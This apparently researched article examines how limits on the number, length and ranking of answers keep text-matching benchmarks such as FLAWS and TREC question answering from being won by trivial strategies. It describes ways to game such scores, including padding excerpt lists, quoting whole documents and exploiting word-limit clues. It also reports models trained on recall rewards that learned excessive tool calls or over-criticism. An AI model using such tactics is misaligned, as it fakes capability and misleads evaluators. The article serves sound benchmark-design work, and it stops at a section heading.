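# Limits on the number, length and ranking of model answers in text-matching evaluations

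## Why returning everything wins when quoted passages are scored

In a text-matching evaluation, a language model answers by returning pieces of text, and a program, a second model or a human assessor compares them with a list of correct pieces. Researchers use these tests to measure how well models find errors in documents, answer questions from a collection of articles, or mark the parts of a text that have some property. A model can easily return a lot of text, so test makers usually limit the number and length of the passages and specify their order.

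### A planted error and the terms for scoring it

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of errors planted in machine-learning papers, gives the example of a paper on collusion among conference reviewers. Reviewers bid on the submissions they want to read, and a bid raises the similarity score that the conference uses to assign papers. In the original paper, a positive bid doubles the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro planted an error by changing the formula so that a bid only adds 0.1. The new sentence reads naturally, but the bonus is now too small to support the paper's main claim that colluders can get themselves assigned up to 30% of one another's papers. Another model then receives the altered PDF and must quote the passages that contain an error, starting with the most serious.

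Each passage a model quotes is an *excerpt*. The *answer key* is the set of passages that the benchmark's makers count as correct. Here it has six entries: the sentence with the rewritten formula, and five sentences elsewhere that report results depending on it. The *match rule* decides whether an excerpt corresponds to an entry. Xi and colleagues count an excerpt as a *hit* if its wording is close enough to an entry, or if a judge model classifies the two as corresponding. Grok 4 returned seven excerpts for this paper. The first five described the datasets and the setup and were misses, the sixth quoted the altered formula and was a hit, and the seventh was a miss. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also asked to find the error, returned four excerpts, none of which was a hit.

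*Recall* is the share of entries in the answer key that the model found, which for Grok 4 was one of six. *Precision* is the share of the model's excerpts that are correct, here one of seven. *Accuracy at k* is the share of test items with at least one hit among the first k excerpts. Grok 4's hit was its sixth excerpt, so this paper counts as a failure at k = 5 and a success at k = 6 and above. Accuracy at k requires only one hit because a human reviewer can work out the error from one correct passage.

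A benchmark could simply ask whether a paper contains an error, but random guessing would get half of such questions right. Even a correct answer can rest on flawed reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a related task, in which a model picks the better of two responses and explains its choice. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, its explanation was still flawed about 26% of the time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling sound solutions from flawed ones but worse at identifying the actual error. Asking a model to quote the passage containing the error removes the 50% chance of guessing correctly, but the model can then score highly by quoting everything.

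### Three trivial strategies

Some scores depend only on which entries of the key the response has matched. Adding an excerpt can match another entry but cannot undo a match, so such a score never falls as the response grows. A response that contains everything in the paper therefore gets the maximum score, whether or not the model understood the paper. This is a *trivial strategy*, a way of scoring well without the ability being tested, and there are at least three such strategies.

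If the match rule accepts an excerpt that contains the key passage along with other text, a model can succeed by returning the whole document as one excerpt. If the rule requires close wording, the model can instead return every sentence as its own excerpt, since one of them will be the faulty sentence. Xi and colleagues mention both strategies when they explain why they restrict the output.

When the key is a name or a short fact, the remaining strategy is to list all the plausible names in one short answer. Asked which conference the reviewer-assignment formula comes from, a model could answer "NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or AAMAS", and a rule that searches for the right name will find it. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a similar case in practice, in which a model trained to name emotions in its own words produced long strings of emotion words, because each extra word raised the chance of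 matching the key and synonyms were not penalized.

The problem is older than language models. Voorhees faced it in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (2003) when choosing a score for systems that gather facts to answer questions such as "What is mold?". She rejected recall as the only measure because it does not reward selectivity: "retrieving the entire document collection would get a perfect score for every question."

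Measuring precision does less to fix this problem than one might expect. Suppose the collusion paper has 300 sentences, and the match rule accepts any excerpt that contains a key passage.

| Response | Recall | Precision, counted in excerpts | What a reviewer has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's seven excerpts | 1/6 | 1/7 | seven short passages |
| The whole paper as one excerpt | 6/6 | 1/1 | the whole paper |
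| Every sentence as its own excerpt | 6/6 | 6/300 | the whole paper |

If precision is the share of returned excerpts that match the answer key, a model that returns every sentence as a separate excerpt scores low, but one that returns the whole paper as a single excerpt gets full marks. A single answer containing a list of names also gets full marks. Measuring precision in words would penalize returning the whole paper, but it wouldn't fix a more basic problem. Precision treats everything outside the key as wrong, and keys for real documents are incomplete.

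In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and scored AI reviewers only on how many they caught. The papers also had unlisted flaws of their own, so he could not tell which of the other comments were mistaken and could not measure precision. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran twelve reviewing systems on papers without planted errors and checked the complaints with other models, computer algebra and executed code. False-positive rates were below 10% for most systems. This suggests that many of the surplus flags in an error-finding test are legitimate, and that a benchmark that counted them all as mistakes would penalize models for correct findings. The check covered only definite complaints and excluded vague remarks, which also take up a reader's time. A cap on output avoids the problem because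 nobody has to decide whether the surplus flags are correct.

### Why number and length limits need each other

A *slot* is one of the limited number of excerpts that a model may return. Capping the slots at ten without limiting their length achieves very little, because a model can return an entire 9,000-word paper in the first slot and get perfect accuracy at k = 1. A length limit alone also fails. If excerpts can be at most 60 words, a model can still cover the same paper by returning 150 of them.

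The two limits together do bound the coverage. If a model has k slots of at most w words each, and the document has N words, then

share of the document covered ≤ k × w / N.

Ten excerpts of 60 words come to 600 words, or about 7% of the 9,000-word paper. To score well on many such papers, a model now has to choose its excerpts with some skill. Xi and colleagues therefore allowed at most ten excerpts, each no longer than the longest key passage for the error in question.

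For a given document, the bound on coverage depends only on the number of slots multiplied by the words allowed in each, so twenty slots of 30 words allow the same coverage as ten slots of 60. The share of the text that can be covered shrinks as documents get longer. Ten slots of 60 words could cover half of a 1,200-word abstract and introduction, or all of a text of 600 words or fewer.

The bound is nearly useless against a list of names. A name takes a word or two, so one 60-word slot can hold about thirty candidates while using less than 1% of the paper's length. In that case, the limit should be on the number of candidate answers inside the slot. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared evaluations for search systems, had a rule of this sort in 2002. According to Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2002 Question Answering Track*, each answer string had to consist of nothing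 more or less than an answer. A list of five conferences breaks that rule even if the right one is among them.

### The reviewer's limited attention

The limits also reflect the work of checking a model's answers. Xi and colleagues envision a model that highlights suspicious passages in a submission for a human reviewer to check. They treat k as a proxy for the reviewer's effort, since each further excerpt is one more passage to verify, and a model that highlights the whole paper saves the reviewer no work.

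The AI conference AAAI added model-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting, and Zubeldia and colleagues say AI peer review reached production scale that year.

In Litvak's runs from March to June 2026, GPT-5.5 without extra reasoning caught 66 of the 100 planted errors. It made 704 comments across the ten papers, about 70 per paper, which leaves roughly eleven comments to read for each planted error caught. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, came last with 30 errors caught, but it made only 125 comments, or about four per catch. A ranking by errors caught puts GPT-5.5 far ahead, but an editor with twenty minutes per submission might reasonably prefer something in between, and a score that counts only catches doesn't help that editor choose.

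The same constraint applies to people who supervise AI systems. Recchia and colleagues built their datasets for research on scalable oversight, which means finding ways for humans, or weaker but trusted models, to check work that is too difficult for them to verify unaided. In one method, a critic model points out flaws in another model's solution, and the overseer judges whether each objection is sound, which takes time and expertise. If the critic objects to every step, its objections will always include the real flaw, but the overseer still has to check every step to find it.

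### Gaming, training and habit

Xi and colleagues present their limits as protection against gaming. A developer could game the scoring by telling a model to quote every sentence, but models also return too much when nobody has planned it.

Training alone can produce this behavior. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a small model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, and in one experiment rewarded it only for recall of the correct calls. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the trained model made 18.33, about half of them repeats. Recall reached 98%, precision fell to 20%, and in 97% of cases the model used up its allowance of calls without giving an answer. With a precision term in the reward, the number of calls stayed within about 0.1 of the number needed.

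Wang and colleagues ran into the same incentive with text rather than tool calls. They trained a model to criticize pairs of responses and at first rewarded it for recall of the points that human critics had made. The model learned to write too many criticisms, and its training reward rose while its results on separate benchmarks got worse. In a check on 49 hand-labeled examples before training, a recall score had agreed with human judgment better than any other variant, at 94%. So a recall score can be accurate on ordinary outputs but misleading once a model trains against it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) makes a similar point about grading by rubric, where a response earns credit for each checklist item it satisfies. This is also a recall score, so a response can do well on it while containing a lot of poor material.

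Models also differ in how many excerpts they habitually return. Xi and colleagues gave five models the same task and the same ten slots. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned a median of four excerpts per paper, while GPT 5 and DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 each returned a median of nine. Nothing suggests that the models that returned more were trying to exploit the benchmark, but they had about twice as many chances at a hit.

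It is hard to say how much of a high score comes from making more comments. Litvak notes that the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments too. Commenting more could raise the score, but the pattern fits equally well with better reviewers having more to report. GPT-5.5 is an exception in his figures. With high reasoning effort, it made 512 comments instead of 704 and caught 71 errors instead of 66. The difference of five errors in a hundred is too small to rely on, as Litvak warns about close scores, but the drop of nearly 200 comments is large, and a score based only on errors caught does not reflect it.

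## Limiting the number of excerpts

FLAWS allows a model ten excerpts per paper. Xi and colleagues applied that limit first when they chose which planted errors to keep, and again when they scored the models.

### Building the benchmark

Xi and colleagues started from 623 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted in 2025. They wanted peer-reviewed papers because a weak paper may have serious errors of its own, and a model that correctly reported one would get no credit. They used only papers first posted online after January 2025, so that they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

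Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 each planted errors in all of these papers. Each model read a paper's LaTeX source, the code used to typeset it, and listed the main claims that evidence could refute. For each claim, it then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. The models were instructed to plant mistakes that the paper's authors might realistically have made, not typos or direct contradictions between neighboring sentences. Gemini produced about six errors per paper and GPT 5 about fifteen.

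Most of these errors never reached the benchmark. A fresh copy of the planting model first removed edits that were not really errors, such as those that only pointed out an existing weakness. It then removed errors that it estimated a model reviewing the PDF would find more than about 20% of the time. A program dropped errors whose original passage it could not locate in the source, often because the planting model had misquoted it. Finally, another fresh copy searched the altered paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error that it found.

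| Errors left after each step | Planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Planted by GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Removing invalid errors | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Removing errors judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Removing errors with no matching passage | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Removing errors that the planting model found | 1,560 | 632 |
| Removing papers that failed to compile | 1,287 | 468 |

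Many papers still had several errors, so Xi and colleagues picked one error per paper at random from each model's set. That left 448 papers with an error from Gemini and 265 with an error from GPT 5, for a total of 713 paper-error pairs. At least 90 of the original papers appear in both sets.

### The limit inside the filter

When the models that planted the errors searched for their own, they had the same limit of ten excerpts as the models in the later test. They also had more help, because they read the LaTeX source instead of the PDF and knew from the instructions that someone had tampered with a claim. Gemini found 47% of the errors that remained at that point, and GPT 5 found 53%.

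FLAWS therefore consists of errors that the planting model missed when allowed ten excerpts. If the filter had allowed only three, the errors that the model caught with its fourth to tenth excerpts would have stayed in, and the test would probably have been easier. Allowing twenty would have made it harder. A FLAWS score is the share of these remaining errors that a model finds, which is likely to be lower than the share it would find of all planted errors.

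The filter also depended on how many of its allowed excerpts the planting model used. GPT 5 returned more than twice as many excerpts as Gemini in the later test. If the two behaved similarly during filtering, Gemini's errors were checked less thoroughly. The three models that planted no errors all found Gemini's easier to detect. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, for example, found 39.3% of them with ten excerpts, against 28.3% of GPT 5's. Xi and colleagues consider it possible that Gemini removed fewer easy errors, but GPT 5 may also plant subtler ones.

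In the test, GPT 5 still found 30.9% of its own planted errors that had survived the filter, and Gemini found 23.4% of its own. Model outputs vary from run to run, and the test has a more lenient match rule than the filter, which compared only wording and did not use a judge model.

### The scores of November 2025

Xi and colleagues published results for five models in November 2025. The table gives accuracy at k on all 713 pairs, with the average number of excerpts per paper in the last column.

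| Model | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 6 | k = 10 | Excerpts returned (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 30.0% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 28.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 21.5% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 20.1% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

The two models with the longest lists also have the highest accuracy at k = 10, well ahead of the rest.

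### Why an empty slot is a wasted chance

An extra excerpt cannot undo a hit, so filling an empty slot never lowers accuracy at k. All four of Gemini's excerpts on the paper about reviewer collusion missed, so six more could have raised its score but not lowered it.

The expected gain is easy to write down. For a list with an empty slot, let q be the probability that the list has missed so far, and p the probability that one more excerpt would be a hit in those cases. Adding that excerpt at the bottom raises the expected accuracy by

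q × p,

which is never negative. It also leaves accuracy at smaller values of k unchanged. A model that wants the best possible score at k = 10 should therefore always return ten excerpts, even if it has to pick the last six at random.

The instructions, however, discourage long lists. They allow "at most 10" excerpts, and only for substantial technical flaws that could get a paper rejected. A model that finds four such flaws and follows the instructions will list only four, so it will tend to score lower than an equally capable model that pads its list with doubtful excerpts.

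The accuracy curves flatten roughly where the models stop listing excerpts. Gemini's accuracy hardly rises after k = 4, and the curves for Grok and Claude level off around k = 6. The models mostly made no further attempts beyond these points, so the flat stretches do not represent a series of failed attempts. GPT 5 and DeepSeek were still gaining at k = 10, and Xi and colleagues think that more slots might raise their scores further.

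GPT 5 leads Gemini by 3.5 percentage points at k = 3, when most lists still have entries, and by 19.3 points at k = 10. Dividing each model's accuracy at k = 10 by its average number of excerpts changes the ranking. Gemini, which is last on accuracy, comes first on this measure, succeeding on 5.2 papers for every 100 excerpts it returned. Grok follows with 4.9, then GPT 5 and DeepSeek with 4.6 each, and Claude with 4.0.

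That division is somewhat unfair to long lists, because a model puts its best candidates first and the later ones bring down the average. GPT 5's later excerpts still raised its accuracy, by 9.1 points between k = 6 and k = 10. It returned roughly two and a half excerpts per paper in that range, so each added between three and four points on average.

Xi and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 115 errors in computer science papers outside machine learning, in fields such as security and programming languages. GPT 5 rose from 17.9% at k = 3 to 46.3% at k = 10, while Gemini rose only from 12.5% to 14.6%. DeepSeek did not follow the earlier pattern, rising only from 23.5% to 27.8%. It may have written shorter lists for these papers, or its later excerpts may have been worse. The published results for this set do not include the excerpt counts needed to tell which.

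### What random excerpts would earn

Separating a model's skill from its tendency to fill the excerpt slots requires a *chance baseline*, the score that random excerpts would earn under the same limits. Xi and colleagues don't report one in their main results or appendices.

A simple calculation shows how much it could matter. Cut a paper into 100 equal blocks, of which m are in the answer key, and draw ten different blocks at random. The first block misses with probability (100 − m)/100. If it does, 99 blocks remain and the second misses with probability (99 − m)/99, and so on up to the tenth. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

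1 − (100 − m)/100 × (99 − m)/99 × … × (91 − m)/91.

This comes to 10% with one block in the key, 19% with two, and 42% with five. The table also gives the results for shorter lists.

| Blocks in the key, out of 100 | 1 random block | 4 random blocks | 9 random blocks | 10 random blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 17% | 19% |
| 5 | 5% | 19% | 38% | 42% |

These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate for FLAWS. The real baseline depends on how many passages each key contains, how long they are compared with the paper, and how much overlap the match rule requires. A random excerpt that shares only a few words with a key passage would usually not count as a match. The filter probably lowers the baseline too, because Xi and colleagues discarded the errors that the planting model found, and errors with many key passages are easier to find by luck.

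Still, in every row a guesser who fills nine slots scores at least twice as high as one who fills four. GPT 5 filled a median of nine slots and scored 39.1%, while Gemini filled a median of four and scored 19.8%. If five blocks in 100 were typical, random guessing would have produced almost exactly these scores, and accuracy at k = 10 would be no evidence that either model can find errors. If one block in 100 were typical, both models would be far above chance and most of GPT 5's lead would be real. The match with the five-block row may well be a coincidence, but only a measured baseline can rule out guessing as the explanation.

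Accuracy at k = 1 gives a partial answer, since list length hardly affects it. GPT 5's first excerpt was a hit on 9.0% of papers and Grok's on 8.8%, both above chance even in the five-block row. Claude's 5.2% would be close to chance in that row but well above it in the others.

We can use the same model of a paper to estimate how much accuracy Gemini lost by stopping early. Suppose it had added six random blocks to each of its lists. The extra blocks could only help on the 80.2% of papers where it had missed. With one key block in 100, six random blocks would include it 6% of the time, so Gemini's accuracy at k = 10 would have risen from 19.8% to about 25%. That would have moved it from last place to third with no improvement in its ability to find errors. With two key blocks it would have reached 29%, and with five about 42%, which is higher than GPT 5's actual score.

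A uniform random draw can also understate how well guessing can score, because errors are not spread evenly. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), a collection of records of AI systems doing scientific work, includes a task in which a model must find the first step where the reasoning went wrong. In the 116 records with an error, a random guess would be right about 7% of the time, while always choosing the first step in the record would be right 68.1% of the time. Part of this concentration comes from the researchers' setup, in which the systems' first substantive action is usually a tool call.

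FLAWS could have weak spots of this kind. At least 465 of its 713 errors involve a passage in a methods section, so a guesser could start there. Quoting the paper's main claims might work even better, because the planting models aimed each error at a main claim, and the key also includes passages elsewhere in the paper that the error makes wrong. In the collusion paper, three of the six key entries are general summaries of the findings. A model that copied those summaries without noticing the altered formula would have scored a hit. Running this strategy on all 713 papers would take little work and provide a useful baseline alongside the random one.

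### Newer models and longer lists

Published scores for newer models come from other sets of planted errors. The AAAI conference's own set, SPECS, was built using a process similar to that of FLAWS. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the conference's full reviewing system had, on average, 21 percentage points higher recall on SPECS than a simpler baseline.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and did not impose a limit of ten. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when they simply asked it to review the whole paper. It caught 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has a model review a paper one passage at a time while keeping a running summary. Both figures are much higher than any on FLAWS, but they don't show how far models have progressed since GPT 5, because the errors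 are different and did not go through the same filter. FLAWS also has only one error per paper, which leaves up to nine slots to spare, whereas Litvak planted ten in each paper, so a limit of ten there would have left no room for a wrong guess.

Nguyen and colleagues think that programs like OpenAIReview help mainly by getting models to write more comments. They compare an average of 19 comments per paper with 3.7 for a single prompt, but the first figure comes from GPT-5.5 and the second from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model. In their other results, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged about 13 comments per paper and 55.8% recall inside OpenAIReview, against 3.7 comments and 31.0% recall with a single prompt. That fits their explanation, although the running summary may account for part of the gain in recall.

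Across models, the link between volume and recall is much weaker. The table shows six models inside OpenAIReview. The comment counts come from a separate set of conference papers without planted errors, so they are only a rough guide to how much each model wrote in the error test.

| Model in OpenAIReview | Comments per paper | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0 | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.9 | 68.1% |
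| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.1 | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 4.5 | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.6 | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 33.0% |

Four of these models wrote about 13 comments per paper, yet the best of them caught twice as many errors as the worst. Grok-4.1-Fast wrote a third as many comments and still beat two of the four. Differences in skill can therefore outweigh differences in volume, and FLAWS does not show that the number of comments alone determines how many errors a model catches.

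Nguyen and colleagues also tested two systems that deliberately return only five to ten high-priority comments. The commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 26.5% of the errors, and an open-source system called 'coarse caught at most 20.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that recall understates the value of such systems, which try to pick out the most important problems instead of listing every one. This is reasonable, but short lists cannot fully explain the low recall, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash typically wrote even fewer comments with a single prompt and caught more errors than it did inside 'coarse.

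Zubeldia and colleagues found that a model can catch more errors while making fewer complaints. They gave GPT-5.5 either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a long set of detailed instructions. On 15 machine-learning papers without planted errors, the detailed instructions cut the number of definite complaints from 131 to 69, or from about nine per paper to about five. On altered copies of the same papers, GPT-5.5 caught 63.9% of the planted errors with the one-sentence request and 81.1% with the detailed instructions.

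### Who enforces the limit

A limit on excerpts can be an instruction to the model, a rule in the scoring program, or both. In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues put the limits on number and length in the prompt and describe no step where the scorer cuts off an overlong response.

For the number of excerpts, this probably makes little difference to the reported scores. Accuracy at k = 10 is defined on the first ten excerpts, so an eleventh cannot help if the scorer follows the definition. Xi and colleagues did consider only the top ten in a preliminary trial that compared possible match rules on 20 other papers. The average list lengths also suggest that models mostly followed the instruction.

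The filter is less protected against extra excerpts because it discarded an error if any excerpt in the planting model's list matched it. An eleventh excerpt could therefore have removed an error that the first ten missed. Benchmark makers can prevent this with a line of code that drops everything after the tenth excerpt, but the word limit needs a separate check.

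## Limiting the length of each excerpt

A word limit must be long enough for a model to quote the faulty passage but too short to include a page of surrounding text. The best evidence on how much the limit matters comes from TREC's 1999 question-answering track, where systems answered the same questions under two limits, one five times as long as the other.

### Five answers of 50 or 250 bytes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs TREC, gave participants a large collection of documents, mostly news articles, and a set of factual questions such as "Who was the first Taiwanese President?" For each question, a system returned five strings of text, with the best answer first. Each string could be at most 250 bytes long in one category and 50 in the other. A byte holds one English letter or space, so the limits were about 40 and 8 words.

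Human assessors judged whether each string answered the question. Twenty participants submitted 45 runs, each one system's complete set of answers, and NIST scored them on 198 questions. A system earned 1 point for a question if its first string was correct, 1/2 if the first correct string was the second, and so on down to 1/5. Its final score was its average over all questions.

AT&T and Southern Methodist University both entered the two categories:

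| System | Score at 250 bytes | Score at 50 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Methodist University's LASSO | 0.645 | 0.555 |
| AT&T, word matching | 0.545 | 0.261 |
| AT&T, names, dates and quantities | – | 0.356 |

In *Answer Extraction*, Abney, Collins and Singhal describe the two AT&T systems. The word-matching system searched for sentences that shared words with the question, giving more weight to rare words and a bonus to pairs of words that appeared together in both. It then returned the best passages, trimmed to fit the length limit. At least one of its five strings was correct for 68% of the questions at 250 bytes and 39% at 50 bytes.

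A short limit can leave no room for the answer in a string that closely matches the question. For example, one question asked who wrote *The Iron Lady: A Biography of Margaret Thatcher*. The text that best matches this question is the title itself, which takes up 47 bytes. A 250-byte string containing the title has plenty of room for an author's name, but a 50-byte string has only three bytes left for one.

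AT&T's other system started from the same search but added a second stage. It extracted names, dates and quantities from the 50 best passages and preferred those that matched the type of question, such as people for a "who" question. Among these, it favored candidates that appeared often or in the top passage. Its second answer to the biography question, "Hugo Young", was correct and ten bytes long.

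NIST's *Overview* of the 1999 track also concludes from the overall results that fairly simple word matching was adequate at 250 bytes, but that 50 bytes required more sophisticated processing. In NIST's *Proceedings* (1999), the company NTT DATA reports that ordinary search techniques worked in its own systems under the longer limit, but that analyzing the question was important under the shorter one. LASSO, which analyzed both grammar and meaning, lost 9 points out of 100 when the limit shrank, whereas AT&T's word matching lost 28.

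The two categories therefore measured different abilities, although the questions were identical. A system could do well at 250 bytes by finding the right part of an article. At 50 bytes, it also had to pick out the answer within that part. The same should hold for finding errors. With a generous limit, a model can quote a whole paragraph that might contain an error, but with a tight limit it has to identify which sentence is wrong.

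The size of AT&T's drop is less certain than its direction, because Abney and colleagues cut sentences down to 50 bytes with "some trimming", and a better method might have kept more of the answers. A tight limit also makes a score more sensitive to weaknesses that have little to do with search. The entity system put a correct answer in its top five for 60% of the questions about people, places, dates and quantities, but for only 15% of the rest. It got none of the questions about sums of money right, because it could not yet extract them. A 250-byte passage would often have included the sum anyway.

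### The rule against lists

A limit of 50 bytes still leaves room for several names, so NIST had its assessors mark a string wrong if it contained several entities of the right kind and did not indicate which one was the answer. For example, a list of five people's names was a wrong answer to a "who" question even if it included the right person.

AT&T's results give an estimate of how much the rule affected scores. The entity system's answers averaged 10.5 bytes, so four of them, separated by commas and spaces, would take up 48 bytes. When one of the system's five answers was correct, it was among the first four about 95% of the time. If the system had been allowed to put those four in its first string and the fifth in its second, its score would have risen from 0.356 to about 0.45 without the system getting any better at answering questions. The remaining space would also have held fifteen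 more candidates.

Applying the rule requires a judge who understands the answer. In *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, Breck, Burger and colleagues describe a program they built that was meant to replace that judge. It accepted a string if the string contained enough words from a list of expected words. On 41 of the submitted runs, the program agreed with the assessors on 93% to 95% of the strings.

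That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the assessors accepted only about 15% of the strings. A program that rejected every string would have agreed with them 85% of the time. Breck and colleagues put this figure at 78%, but the counts in their table give 85%.

The assessors rejected 548, or about 11%, of the 5,027 strings that the program marked correct for containing every expected word. One question asked who had fired Maria Ybarra from her position with the San Diego council, and the answer was Bruce Henderson. A returned passage mentioned her firing and "Jim Sills, Henderson's top assistant", but it didn't say who had fired her, and the assessor marked it wrong.

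Breck and colleagues argue that a program can ignore surplus words if all responses are roughly the same length, and they think the byte limits achieved this. But a limit sets only a maximum. AT&T's entity system used about a fifth of its allowed space and received no credit for being brief, although it competed against strings that filled all 50 bytes.

### From short answers to exact ones

NIST kept both limits in 2000 and dropped the 250-byte category in 2001. In 2002 it replaced the remaining byte limit with a requirement that each string contain only the answer. Voorhees notes that systems in earlier years could return text snippets with an answer somewhere inside. The 2002 systems also gave only one answer per question, and a new score rewarded them for identifying which of their answers were right.

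An exact-answer rule removes the room for extra text that a byte limit leaves, but assessors then have to decide where an answer begins and ends. NIST gave them a separate label, "inexact", for strings that contained a correct answer plus extra words, or only part of a correct answer. Assessors did not always agree on when to use it.

Some of AT&T's correct answers from 1999 show how such disagreements arise. Asked for the first Taiwanese president, the system returned "Taiwanese President Li Teng hui", which repeats two words of the question. It returned "Dr Peter Horne" for the managing director of a computer company and "562 calories" for the number of calories in a Big Mac. A strict assessor might object to the title in the first answer but accept "Dr" in the second. Readers can also disagree about whether the word "calories" is unnecessary or a required unit.

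Assessors disagreed even before the rule changed. *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000) found legitimate differences of opinion even about short factual answers, but these had little effect on the ranking of systems in 1999. Breck and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.956 between rankings based on one assessor and the official rankings based on three, where 1 would mean an identical order. However, that figure comes from the years of byte limits, so it does not measure the effect of disputes over exactness.

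Planted errors would be harder to mark exactly than names. In the collusion paper, the exact error could be the "0.1" in the formula, the whole formula, or the sentence around it. A word limit makes it unnecessary to choose between these, because it allows an excerpt to include some extra text.

### Summaries of a fixed length

Researchers who evaluate automatic summaries faced the same problem. From 2001 to 2007, NIST ran the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), where systems summarized news articles within set lengths. In 2004, for example, the limit was 75 bytes for a summary of one article and 665 bytes for a summary of a group of related articles. NIST cut off anything beyond the limit.

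The main automatic score that year was ROUGE, developed by Chin-Yew Lin. It measured recall, the share of words or word sequences in human-written summaries that also appeared in the system's summary. A longer summary has more chances to include those words, so recall compares summaries fairly only when they are about the same length.

Later research on neural networks largely dropped the fixed lengths. Researchers switched to a version of ROUGE called F1, which combines recall with precision and so takes some account of surplus words. If a summary has n words, the reference has r words, and m words match, then

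F1 = 2m / (n + r).

Suppose the system's summary and the reference summary each have 100 words and 40 match, which gives an F1 of 0.40. The system then adds 50 words, of which only 15 match. Precision falls from 40% to 37%, but recall rises from 40% to 55%, and F1 rises to 0.44. In general, extra words raise F1 whenever the share of them that match is more than half the current F1. Here, more than one added word in five must match, which could happen through common words alone, even if the added text has little relevant content.

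In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?* (2019), Sun, Shapira and colleagues varied the length of summaries from the same system. As the summaries got longer, F1 rose steeply and then slowly declined, so a new system could appear better because it had learned a favorable length. They proposed dividing each score by the score of a random summarizer at the same length, and some published comparisons looked different after this correction. In a small test, human ratings also tended to rise with length, so replacing automatic scoring with human raters would not have solved the problem.

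Evaluations still limit the length of answers written by language models. TREC's retrieval-augmented generation track, in which a model searches a collection and writes an answer with citations, began in 2024 with a maximum of 400 words per answer and ran again in 2025. That maximum is about ten times the longer limit of 1999, because the track's questions require explanations instead of names. Part of the scoring counts how many of the expected facts an answer includes, and extra text within the 400 words does not lower that part of the score.

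### A different limit for each planted error

TREC and DUC set one limit for all the questions in a task. In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues set a separate limit for each error, equal to the word count of that error's longest key excerpt, and state it in the prompt. The six key excerpts for the collusion paper are 29 to 42 words long, which implies a limit of about 42. Ten excerpts could then cover about 420 words.

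Separate limits allow every key excerpt to fit. A single 30-word limit for the whole benchmark would have prevented a model from quoting five of these six excerpts in full, while a 200-word limit would have let it surround a one-line formula with several paragraphs.

The model can also use the word limit to guess what kind of passage to look for. A limit of 15 words suggests a short statement or a formula, while 250 suggests something like a proof or a description of an algorithm. Because the limit equals the length of an actual key excerpt, a program could even search for passages of that length.

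Suppose a paper has 300 sentences, spread evenly in length from 11 to 50 words. Only seven or eight will have exactly 42 words. If the longest key excerpt is one of these sentences, a program can guarantee a hit by quoting all of them within its ten slots.

The search would be less precise in FLAWS. The answer key comes from the LaTeX source but the models read a PDF, so passages with formulas have different word counts in the two, and some excerpts in the key span several sentences. If the program had to allow for a difference of two words either way, it would have about 37 candidates. Ten of these chosen at random would include the right one about 27% of the time, compared with about 3% without the length clue.

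In the collusion paper, the 42-word excerpt is a general summary of the findings and contains no formula, so its length is the same in both versions. A model could find it by length without detecting anything wrong with the paper. A model without tools would probably struggle to count the words in 300 sentences, but one that can run code could do so easily. Rounding each limit up to the next multiple of 50 would remove most of the clue but allow a little extra space.

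Basing the limit on the longest key excerpt has a different weakness. If an error has five key excerpts of about 40 words and one of 200, the model may use 200 words in each of its ten excerpts. Together these can cover 2,000 words, or 22% of a 9,000-word paper, whereas a 40-word limit would keep them under 5%. How much this helps a guesser depends on the match rule, but a chance baseline for FLAWS would have to use each error's own limit. A separate cap on the total number of words would allow one long quotation but not ten.

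The lengths also depend on the models that built the benchmark. The answer key combines the passages rewritten by the model that planted the error with others that a fresh copy of that model listed as affected. If the model quotes a whole paragraph when a sentence would be enough, it raises the limit for every model tested on that error. Gemini and GPT 5 may differ in how much they quote, which could partly explain why one model's set of errors is harder than the other's.

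### Excerpts longer than the limit

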